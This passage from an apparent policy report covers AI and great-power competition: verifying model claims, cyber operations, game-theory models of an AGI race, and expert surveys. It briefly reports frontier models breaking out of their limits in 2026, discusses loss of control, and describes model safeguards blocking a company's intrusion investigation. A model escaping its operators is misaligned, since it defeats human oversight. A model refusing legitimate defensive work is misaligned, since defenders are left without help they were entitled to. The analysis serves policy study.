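A country would also have to keep its data centers running under attack. Participants at the Perry World House conference expected data centers and their power supplies to become targets if armed forces came to depend on them. Even the country with the most compute could therefore lose much of it in the first week of a war. The participants recommended spreading data centers across several regions, keeping backups in allied countries and maintaining systems that work without the cloud.

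Fewer groups agreed about compute than about adoption. Only the Livermore workshop and the Perry World House conference affirmed that compute limits progress, while three groups affirmed that adoption is slow. The gap would look smaller if every complaint about scarce inputs counted as support for the claim about compute.

### Claims that governments can't check

A government may need to check a domestic company's claims about a model, or what a rival state says or appears to be doing. These tasks require different tools, but the readouts often describe them as a single lack of capacity.

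#### A company's claims

To check a company's claim, testers need access to the model, problems that the company hasn't trained it on, and people who can judge the results. Participants at the Capitol roundtable thought familiar benchmarks, such as the admission test for American law schools, were poor guides to the abilities that matter for security. It would be more useful to know whether a system can carry out a long research project on its own, but testing that could take weeks and require specialists to grade the results.

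Survey respondents complained of chronic underinvestment in such testing, and some warned that companies can use officials' dependence on them to shape policy in their own interest. One respondent thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future but underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Officials therefore can't correct for hype just by discounting everything a company tells them.

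The U.S. Commerce Department has had a center that tests AI models since 2024, and Britain has its AI Security Institute, so the respondents who said the government has no independent capacity to test models overstated the problem. But general tests don't show whether a model will work inside a particular weapon or command system, with that system's data and users. The armed forces would have to test that themselves, and the respondents' complaint is more convincing about this kind of testing.

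Governments also struggled to establish the facts after something went wrong. When frontier models broke out of their limits in the summer of 2026, outsiders learned what happened mainly from three reports by the organizations involved. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these reports varied in detail and rigor, and ask what instructions the testers had given the models. The answer matters because a model that ignores a clear instruction is a different problem from one that follows a badly written instruction. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records.

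Checks also have to be fast, because a president who has to answer a company's request for help this week has little use for verification that takes three months. Girven lists rapid analysis of AI threats among the needs that recurred in Two Moonshots.

#### A rival's claims

American officials can download any Chinese model with open weights and test it for as long as they like. This lets them examine some Chinese models more freely than the closed models of American companies, which they can study only on terms the companies accept or the law requires. But they can't ask the Chinese government to hand over a secret model for testing, and the models they most need to know about, such as one a rival's military has built for its own use, are the least likely to be available.

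Analysts sometimes have to rely on indirect signs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and satellites. The documents show what the Chinese military wants to buy, but not whether it has received those systems or whether they work.

AI is also making some of this indirect evidence less reliable. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool in Google Earth that let anyone generate fake satellite images. Within a day, images appeared that seemed to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. A government with its own satellites can take another picture, but journalists, researchers and smaller states that rely on commercial images may have no quick way to check whether an image is real. Declining confidence in imagery and intercepted signals was among the survey respondents'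 top concerns about AI in information operations.

Participants at the Perry World House conference proposed that allies run permanent joint programs to test military AI under conditions that include false signals and corrupted data. Smaller allies could then share the cost and the scarce specialists, and each country would find faults that the others had missed. The allies would learn a great deal about the systems they planned to use, but they would still have to estimate the abilities of any model a rival kept secret.

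## Where they split: whether a lead in software alone would be decisive

People who agree that armed forces adopt AI slowly and that rivals catch up quickly can still disagree about whether better software could let one great power impose its will on another. None of the events in the previous section's table settled the question. Their published summaries give few reasons, so the detailed arguments come mostly from papers published under individuals' names.

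### The case for a decisive lead

The best-known argument that a lead would be decisive comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He could be right about superintelligence even if AI that merely matches human experts gives a much smaller advantage.

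Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who doubts many of the claims made for AGI, sorts them into four kinds in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Advocates expect military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, defenses that could stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Missile defense would need interceptors and economic growth would need factories, so a software-only advantage would have to come mainly from cyberattacks, manipulation or better use of existing forces. The broader argument is that AI would also speed up the invention of everything else.

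#### A century of research in ten years

Pruet, Makanju and two OpenAI colleagues asked senior national security leaders what AI developers could tell them that would help. In the resulting paper, *AI and International Security* (2026), they imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so by 2040 the science would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them was first deployed, the science would be 50 years past the level expected when the class retires.

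OpenAI's factor of ten is an assumption that others share. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, whose goal is to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues thought the case for a large speedup was getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of the speedup.

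The paper describes one way AI might make submarines easier to find. Superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, but they work only when very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI might help researchers discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when the paper came out.

A faster pace of discovery would favor one country only if its rival couldn't match it. Pruet and colleagues therefore ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI compute could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. If discoveries rose in proportion to compute, the country would make ten times as many as its rival. If each doubling of compute brought only 40 percent more discoveries, it would make about three times as many. Some of the compute might also be in the wrong place during a crisis. Pruet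 and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to get its country's data centers working for national purposes after deciding to use them that way.

#### Submarines, silos and traps

Many arguments for a decisive lead are about disarming a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon stresses how hard it is to find submarines and mobile launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives another reason why disarming such a rival is nearly impossible today: an attacker's missiles aren't fast and accurate enough to destroy the silos before the enemy can fire. Better software could help find the targets if existing sensors already collect enough information. It would do less to increase the missiles' speed, which depends mostly on hardware.

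Better planning might help without any new hardware. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive to an opponent who hasn't thought far enough ahead. Suppose a navy moves its fuel to a port that looks safer, but this leads to disaster at the seventh step of the exchange. A planner that can reliably look only six steps ahead will fall into the trap, while one that can look seven ahead will avoid it. A small improvement in foresight could therefore make a large difference, and the side with more foresight could set traps for the other.

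A country could also use AI to work out a rival's technical secrets without spying. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, now the basis of secure internet communication, and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. A capable model might rediscover such a secret from the underlying mathematics or physics. This would help followers as well as leaders, because a country that was behind could work out how the leader's newest weapon operates.

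How decisive a lead in software would be depends on whether AI improves gradually or in jumps. Pruet and colleagues describe three possible worlds. In the first, AI improves gradually. In the second, a small lead in resources suddenly brings much greater abilities. The third is intermediate, with "spiky" AI that is extraordinary at a few things. They give cybersecurity as an example of a spike that could come well before AGI.

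Pruet and colleagues treat whether a lead would be decisive as an open question, even though OpenAI sells AI and may benefit if governments consider it vital to their security. They include an objection from an interviewee, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig. He thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well institutions absorb it, and compares an unprepared military to a guest at a feast who can't eat because their "jaw is wired shut".

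### The case against

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote the most complete reply based on how wars are fought. Weisiger argues that even if AGI made better or faster decisions than people, neither advantage would guarantee victory against a competent enemy.

#### What intelligence can't do

An enemy at war tries to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker chooses among four river crossings by rolling a four-sided die, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. Even a superintelligent defender will pick the right crossing only a quarter of the time, because no one can predict the attacker's choice before the roll.

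Weisiger also points out that famous victories over strong opponents have usually been gambles. In 1940 Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come and sent its armored forces through the Ardennes. If French and British commanders had recognized the plan sooner, they could have cut those forces off. An AGI might have told Germany that this was its best gamble, but the plan could still have failed.

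He also expects a new military AGI to have blind spots, because the AI systems of 2025 could solve hard problems but sometimes failed at basic reasoning. This part of his argument is the most likely to become outdated, since later models may have fewer such faults. An enemy would still have a strong incentive to search for any that remained, and the military using the AGI might discover them only in combat.

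#### What speed can't do

Some proposed wonder weapons depend on acting faster than people can. Weisiger accepts that swarms of drones might overwhelm local defenses, or that constant surveillance might leave troops nowhere to hide, but he expects enemies to develop countermeasures, as in Ukraine, where both sides now use jammers and simple netting against drones. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. The army with AGI would have to keep replacing drones, sensors and vehicles, so the output of its factories would limit how long its advantage lasted.

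Ordinary AI may also provide much of the benefit of speed before AGI exists. An advanced military using it would then be at less of a disadvantage against an opponent with AGI, although a poorly prepared one could be in serious trouble. A software lead might therefore decide a war against a weak country but do much less against China or the United States.

Winning battles doesn't always bring the political result a government wants. Weisiger notes that American forces had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but the United States couldn't impose the governments it wanted. He doubts that perfect propaganda would solve this problem. People in an occupied country might resist more stubbornly if they suspected that a message came from an enemy's AGI.

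#### From an idea to a weapon

Fearon, whose argument about nuclear weapons appears in the same volume as Mueller's chapter, also thinks AGI could help a country fighting a conventional war seize or hold territory that no nuclear power considers vital, much as early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that once several countries had AGI, defenders would benefit more, because attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire.

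Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions before it became a weapon, and thousands more decisions before an army could use it well. The people making those decisions would have different interests and information, and a better model couldn't simply settle their conflicts. Fearon concludes that the most important military effect of AGI may come from using it to make a country's defense industry far more efficient, which would be a large advantage but would depend on more than software.

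Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes several steps to winning through AI, any of which can fail. A country has to develop and deploy better AI, that AI has to provide a competitive advantage, and leaders need a plan for turning the advantage into victory despite what the enemy does. Lohn expects AI to be decisive in some applications, but he thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit how many there are, and that one country's AI may not be far enough ahead for long enough. In other applications, he thinks AI could make no difference or even do harm.

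CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, from August 2026, sets out ways Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as AGI develops. Counting only the potential gains would give a misleading picture of a lead, because the same technology that improved a country's weapons might also disrupt its economy or alarm its allies.

Mueller adds that coming second might suit China. He assumes that militaries and economies will need more than a few years to integrate AGI. Chinese leaders might therefore let American companies do the expensive early work, copy the results through espionage, and expect to use them more effectively. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

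### How each side can answer the other

Choosing a crossing at random protects an attacker only until the troops start moving. Good sensors could then show which crossing they were heading for, and faster analysis would give the defender more time to respond. Fearon claims only that AGI couldn't anticipate a random choice before the order went out. Those who think a software lead would be decisive can therefore accept the mathematics and still expect AI to help by shortening how long the enemy's choice stays secret.

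The example of Ukraine has a similar weakness. Jammers and nets keep up with drones there partly because neither side adapts much faster than the other. If one side could design and field new drones ten times as fast as the other, the slower side might always be defending against last month's model. Neither army has had that kind of advantage, so Ukraine isn't evidence of how such a war would end.

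Skeptics can reply that Pruet and colleagues' example speeds up science but not production. By 2040 researchers might know how to build sensors that would otherwise have taken until 2130, but someone would still have to manufacture them, put them in the ocean and learn to tell a submarine from a whale. An enemy could also weaken a system's planning by hiding information and creating false signals, because Pruet and colleagues define foresight as what a system can do under realistic time, computing power and noise.

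Advocates might answer that AGI would do much of this work too. It could design the factory, write the control software, run the tests in simulation and train the operators. That would shorten the stages that are mostly expert thinking more than those that involve pouring concrete or waiting for good weather.

The same delays can hurt the defender. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them. But Lake Qinghai has no outlet to the sea, so China would have to build or assemble submarines on its shore. That could take years, during which the attacker's sensors might already be working. Slow construction favors whichever country has less left to build when the breakthrough comes, whether it is attacking or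 defending.

### An invented example of how long a lead lasts

The numbers in this example are invented to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose one country makes a breakthrough in AI, and its rival needs nine months to copy each resulting capability or field a working defense against it. As in the earlier calculation about adoption and spread, the leader's usable window is those nine months minus the time the leader needs to field the capability.

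| | Rival's catch-up time | Leader's fielding time | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tool | 9 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| Undersea sensor network | 9 months | 84 months | None |
| The same network, fielded ten times faster | 9 months | 8.4 months | 0.6 months |

The leader has eight months to use the cyber tool. At ordinary fielding speed, the sensor network gives the leader no advantage, because the rival has an answer to it more than six years before it is ready. If AI makes fielding ten times faster, the leader has about 18 days to use the network.

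The dispute is largely over that speedup. With a nine-month lead, any speedup below about 9.3 (84 divided by 9) leaves no window for the sensor network, and a speedup of 20 gives a window of almost five months. People who expect AGI to run factories and shipyards may find a factor of 20 reasonable, but those familiar with how the Pentagon buys ships may find a factor of two optimistic.

A single average can also hide a stage that AI can't shorten. Suppose ships need 12 of the 84 months to lay sensors on the seabed, and AI makes only the other 72 months of work ten times faster. The total is then 19.2 months (12 plus 7.2), and the window disappears. Even if AI reduced the other 72 months to nothing, the 12 months at sea would still be longer than the lead.

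The rival's catch-up time matters too. If its only good defense were a new kind of submarine, it might need ten years instead of nine months, and the leader would have a window of three years even without any speedup. But ships laying thousands of sensors are hard to hide, so the rival could start work on its answer before the network was finished.

A usable window would be decisive only if the leader did something during those eight months or 18 days that the rival couldn't reverse afterwards, such as destroying the rival's nuclear forces, winning a war or forcing the rival to accept a settlement.

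### Cyber operations

Cyber operations, the subject of RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, are the clearest candidate for a software-only advantage, but the historical record gives the idea less support. Weisiger notes that no cyberattack has disabled a society the way people once feared, even though Russia has had every reason to use its full capabilities against Ukraine.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former head of cyber policy at the Pentagon, explains why cyber operations have disappointed. According to Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, three limits have kept them mostly tactical, meaning that they help with a particular task but rarely cause broad, lasting damage:

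- Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence.
- Complicated secrecy rules have made operations hard to organize.
- Sophisticated attacks on a large scale need more experts than attackers have been able to assemble.

Sulmeyer expects AI to affect all three limits, but mainly the shortage of experts. He thinks AI will greatly expand what cyber operations can achieve, particularly through agents that can pursue goals with some independence. The past record is therefore weaker evidence against future cyberattacks than it looks. If attacks stayed small partly because skilled people were scarce, a country that could run thousands of capable agents wouldn't face the same limit.

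#### Experts are becoming less scarce

AI's cyber skills improved quickly in 2025. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, the AI security firm Irregular found that the best models failed nearly all of its expert-level attack challenges until the middle of that year but succeeded at 60 percent by late fall. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, reports that AI agents have already carried out significant parts of state-sponsored cyber campaigns on their own.

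In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance did not improve people's performance on cyberattack tasks by a statistically significant margin, and people who had it almost never solved the hardest tasks. In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made cyberattack abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

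This supports Sulmeyer's claim about experts but weakens the case for a lasting national lead. If a novice can get expert-level help from an AI agent, so can a rival government. The leader's advantage then depends on how much better its best model is than the models everyone else can use, and on how many copies each side can run.

#### Uncertain effects matter most for a first strike

Even with enough experts, an attacker can't know exactly what an attack will do. Malicious code meant to shut down a power grid for a week might fail within an hour, or spread to hospitals in an allied country. An AI could rehearse the attack on a copy of the target network, but the attacker would need accurate information about the network to make the copy, and the defender could change the real one at any time.

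Attackers can tolerate this uncertainty for many purposes. Just Security cites the 2015 breach at the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and stole the security clearance files of millions of people. Spies can miss some files and still learn a great deal. Fearon argues that a disarming strike has to work without any failures and cannot be rehearsed. Easing the shortage of experts would therefore make large campaigns of theft and disruption much more likely, but would do less to make such a strike reliable.

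Weisiger adds that even an AGI would have no reliable way around an "air gap", the isolation from outside networks that Fearon recommends. An attacker can sometimes cross one. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, got into an isolated facility, probably on a USB drive. But a disarming strike would require crossing many air gaps at about the same time.

#### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

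Experts disagree about whether a lead in software alone would be decisive, partly about timing. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that advances in AI will probably favor attackers in the near term, because AI shortens important stages of an attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also expects short-term openings for attackers, especially against organizations that are slow to adopt AI, but it expects defenders to have the advantage in the long term.

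Maschmeyer argues in *Deception and Detection* that defenders have more to gain from AI overall. He thinks cyberattacks need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defense needs pattern recognition, which they do very well. The results from Irregular and RAND seem to weaken his claim about deception. Attackers also may not need much creativity if they can quickly find an ordinary flaw that nobody has fixed.

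If the forecasts of an early advantage for attackers are right, a country that leads in cyber AI has a reason to use its lead before defenses improve. Even a short period of attacker advantage would therefore be dangerous, though the leader's own poorly defended utilities would also be exposed.

Even if a country has the best models, its defenders may not be able to use them. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found intruders in its networks, it tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude and Fable models. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. A government could arrange special access for trusted defenders, but it would have to decide before an attack who qualified.

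#### Cyberattacks combined with existing forces

A country might gain more by using a cyber lead to support its existing forces. Fearon, who generally doubts that AGI would be decisive, says it could "greatly empower conventional operations" if one side could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the other's command systems. He expects this to hold at least in the short run, but doesn't know whether the scenario is realistic or whether the victim would notice beforehand.

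If China could switch off most American military communications in the western Pacific for three weeks, it could attack Taiwan during that time with the ships, aircraft and missiles it already had. This would fit the definition of a software-only advantage, since China would need no new weapons or forces. Washington might be unable to reverse the result once its communications were working again.

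Even that wouldn't let China impose its will on the United States in general, because American nuclear weapons would still protect the homeland. But it might decide Taiwan's fate, which matters a great deal to both governments. A software lead could therefore decide one war without giving the country that holds it the overall dominance that Aschenbrenner predicts.

If both sides had similar cyber abilities, Fearon thinks the effect might slightly favor peace. Neither government could be sure its own weapons would work, or tell whether a failure was the enemy's doing, so both would have more reason to avoid starting a complicated operation.

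### Preparing without knowing who is right

Mueller thinks even a mistaken fear of a rival's AGI could lead to an attack, so he advises the country in the lead not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the U.S. government has limited influence over such claims, because companies and individuals have strong reasons to make AGI sound powerful to investors.

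Careful claims can also lose their qualifications when others repeat them. Mitre told the Senate that AGI "might" produce a decisive wonder weapon. The Washington Times (2025) opened its report by saying that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for such weapons to emerge suddenly, and quoted the "might" only further down. An official in Beijing who read only the opening could reasonably conclude that American experts expected these weapons.

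To discourage attacks on AI projects, Mueller considers better protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance, all of which have drawbacks. A country has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can look for the one place it left exposed. Threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance might involve sharing technology or leaving some data centers easier to attack. Mueller recommends starting with steps that don't undermine the others, such as getting better at identifying who is behind a cyberattack.

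*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops this into a broader plan. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still strike back. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

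In the invented example, this would shorten the time a country needs to respond to a rival's breakthrough. If the United States could counter a new Chinese cyber tool in two months instead of nine, China's window would shrink from eight months to one. The United States wouldn't have to predict exactly which tool China would build, as long as it could detect intrusions, replace damaged systems and keep fighting without some of its networks.

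Another RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), examines how AI affects quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against defense. It advises the U.S. military to use AI for large numbers of weapons, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Decoys and independent units would also help ordinary forces against an enemy with better AI, which would have more to find and fewer headquarters to disable.

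Preparing to withstand a rival's breakthrough makes most sense if the damage would be limited, or slow enough for a country to recover. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a country that had only made itself resilient might lose anyway. Resilience would still be worthwhile if it delayed defeat long enough for the country to build a comparable system, but a government certain of his forecast would probably spend most of its money on building superintelligence first.

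## Where they split: racing, restraint and advance warning

Two governments could agree on the value of a lead in AI and still choose opposite policies, because racing for the lead also creates risks that both would share. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps wants to reach AGI quickly and Brundage thinks rushing is the danger, though both fear a war that starts with a misjudgment. Players in Two Moonshots heard the same scenario and also split between trying to outpace China and seeking an understanding with it.

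### The race as a game between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reduce the choice to a simple game. Two countries each decide, without knowing what the other has chosen, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by shifting resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The result depends on four quantities:

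- *A* is what the first country gains, including what it gains by adopting AGI afterwards.
- *B* is what the second country gains by adopting AGI that the other has built.
- *x* is the chance that a country holding back still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

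Abraham and colleagues use only symbols. To illustrate, this report sets *A* to 100, *B* to 20 and *x* to 0.2, so that a country racing against a cautious rival wins four times out of five. The table shows what each country can expect when the shared cost is small and when it is large.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the racer, 26 for the other | 44 for the racer, −4 for the other |
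| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

With a shared cost of 10, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 74 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 26 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 50, although both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a kind of game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

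With a shared cost of 40, racing alone brings only 44, so a country that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to race. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too, since it gets 20 instead of −4. Restraint and racing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

A country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, before subtracting the shared cost. Here that gain is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is less than the gain, and restraint can last if it is more.

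People who disagree about whether a lead would be decisive are largely disagreeing about the size of *A* − *B*. Someone who expects the first country to dominate the second will think the gap is so large that only an enormous shared risk could justify holding back. If coming second were as good as coming first, the gap would be zero, and any shared risk would make restraint stable.

#### How much trust restraint needs

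Under the same payoffs, holding back gains a country *c* − 24 if its rival also holds back and loses it 24 if the rival races, so it should hold back only if the chance of the rival doing so is more than 24 divided by *c*. A government that thinks the race is more dangerous therefore needs less trust in its rival. The threshold is 80 percent with a shared cost of 30, 60 percent with a cost of 40 and 10 percent with a cost of 240.

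Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation will require each country to be able to verify what the other is doing. They also assume that both countries see the risks alike, which may be the least realistic part of the model. If they don't, one government that isn't worried is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington puts the shared cost at 10 and Beijing puts it at 40, and each knows the other's view. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, so Beijing will race too, even though it dreads the race.

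Abraham and colleagues also assume that the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so in their model a country that joins a race adds nothing to the danger. This may make unilateral restraint look worse than it is. They acknowledge that two racers could be more dangerous than one. If joining raised the shared harm by more than 24, a country would do better to hold back even when its rival was racing.

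#### When the game lasts for years

Countries can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until somebody builds AGI. In each round, the countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, these benefits matter more and the prize for being first matters less.

In one version, each country picks a pace and keeps to it. Suppose the shared cost is again 10 and each round is a year. If AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any year, mutual restraint is stable only if each country gains at least 0.7 more per year from it than from racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 14. A government that expects AGI by 2027 will therefore find restraint much harder to justify than one that expects it in 2050, even if they agree about everything else.

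In another version of the game, both countries hold back until one races, and then both race permanently. That threat can keep both cautious if AGI is probably far off and both countries are better off in the meantime if both are cautious than if both race. The threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating before AGI arrives and ends the game.

In the repeated game, racing affects who gets AGI and how risky it is, but not the chance of AGI arriving in a given year. This limitation matters for the dispute between Kreps and Brundage because the model leaves out both Kreps's main reason for hurrying, which is to shorten the dangerous period before AGI, and a common reason for slowing down, which is to gain time for safety research and diplomacy.

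### Whether the other country would hold back

Small changes to such models can reverse their conclusions. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts with a similar prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country's best choice is to sabotage the other. Root finds that wonder weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the competition worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, whereas in the game by Abraham and colleagues, repetition can make restraint easier. In both models, cooperation is possible once the shared dangers are large enough.

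Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In the RAND model, this holds only if both governments judge the shared losses to be greater than the gain from racing and each is confident enough that the other will comply. Game theory can't establish that Washington and Beijing hold these beliefs.

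The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, doubts that China would comply with limits on AI. It argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing the parts it dislikes, and that AI limits would therefore hurt the United States more. This is a reason to demand verification, but trade is an imperfect comparison. Breaking a trade rule usually harms other countries, while a country that secretly races toward a dangerous AGI also endangers itself. The comparison is stronger if Chinese leaders think the danger is small.

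The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. CNAS reports that their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. AI was also on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that September, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). When racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, the result depends on what each side expects of the other, and talks can change those expectations. Talks can do much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would want to race even if it believed the other's promises.

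Some of the people building frontier AI also want governments to coordinate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an open letter from the summer of 2026, signed by over 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies. It asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Their companies are racing, so the request is consistent with people preferring to slow down together but being unwilling to do so alone.

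### How practitioners divided over speed

The 2026 survey asked respondents to choose between the speed of AI development and safety. No position won a majority.

| Preferred balance | Share |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritize speed | 2 percent |
| Lean toward speed | 27 percent |
| Balanced | 38 percent |
| Lean toward safety | 20 percent |
| Strongly prioritize safety | 12 percent |

In total, 29 percent favored speed and 32 percent favored safety. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as slightly skewed toward caution, but if all 111 people answered, the difference is only three or four people. The difference is clearer at the extremes, where about 13 people strongly favored safety and two strongly favored speed. The "balanced" answer is also hard to interpret, because one person might choose it to mean testing every model for a month before release and another to mean carrying on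 as now.

Respondents agreed more about what kind of AI to build. Only 10 percent wanted to prioritize general-purpose, highly autonomous systems, the combination closest to what many people mean by AGI. Twenty-eight percent preferred general systems with little autonomy, another 28 percent preferred autonomous systems with a narrow purpose, and 22 percent wanted systems that were neither general nor very autonomous. Many of those who lean toward speed may therefore want faster progress on something other than AGI. They could support rapid military adoption of narrow tools but oppose a race to AGI.

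Both camps appear in the written answers. One respondent complained that leaders had focused so much on risk that they limited innovation. Others wanted to move resources toward arms control, even if that meant less capable AI. Many saw AI's main opportunity in preventing conflict, while a vocal minority thought the real advantage lay in American primacy. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, these opinions differed by profession, so the balance of opinion at any meeting may depend on which professions the organizers invite.

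A majority wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, but only 44 percent had confidence in international coordination as a way to reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest figure for any measure on the list. About three-quarters had confidence in testing and evaluation, which a country can do without its rival's consent. In the RAND model, someone who wants an agreement but thinks it will probably fail might still advise racing.

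### Whether anyone would see AGI coming

Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system. Thirty-nine percent were confident, 39 percent were skeptical, and only 5 percent were very confident. In the report's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner describe a disagreement about whether loss of control would be visible before it mattered, but the published result is about warning of AGI itself. These are different questions, since a government might watch AGI approach for two years and still have no warning before a particular system escaped its operators.

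How much warning there is depends largely on who receives it. If a company's model began to do most of its research, the company's engineers might know within weeks, while officials would know only if the company told them. Washington would learn of a similar advance in a Chinese laboratory through intelligence, if at all. People may disagree about whether there will be signs because those who are confident are thinking of the engineers and those who are skeptical are thinking of the president.

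Respondents also said no framework or process exists for turning a warning into a decision. One expected signals but asked whether people would be sufficiently prepared for the larger event that followed. If inspectors needed a year to set up checks on both countries' data centers, six months' warning would be too short for an agreement but might be enough to secure a laboratory against theft.

Doubt about advance warning makes the choice between racing and restraint more urgent but doesn't settle it. People who fear Chinese dominance can conclude from this doubt that the United States must accelerate now because it won't get a second chance, while people who fear an uncontrolled AI can conclude that developers must slow down now. Only people who expect a warning can reasonably put off the decision.

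A clear warning could also be dangerous, because it could set off the preemptive attack that Brundage and Mueller fear. The most widely discussed proposal for managing this danger is probably "mutual assured AI malfunction", according to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an article in RAND's newsletter on AGI. The proposal comes from a 2025 report by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect each power to deter its rivals from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. The threat requires good information about a rival's progress, so a sign that AGI is close would also be the signal to attack.

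### People who reject AGI as a basis for policy

The survey respondents who rejected AGI and ASI as ideas for policy gave different reasons. One argued that the government can improve its capabilities without taking a view on how likely AGI is. Others suspected a commercial motive. They said that companies define AGI in ways that ignore the tools a model depends on, and change the definition to attract investment.

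The argument about capabilities works well for ordinary purchases, because a navy that needs better maintenance software can test what is on sale and buy the best. It works less well for decisions that take years to produce results, such as whether to negotiate an inspection system or build power plants for data centers, because their value depends on what AI will be able to do by then. Suspicion of companies is a good reason for governments to write their own definitions, but it isn't evidence that very capable AI is far away.

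People can reject the concept without becoming complacent. One respondent thought the United States was greatly overestimating the returns from current AI and greatly underestimating its risks.

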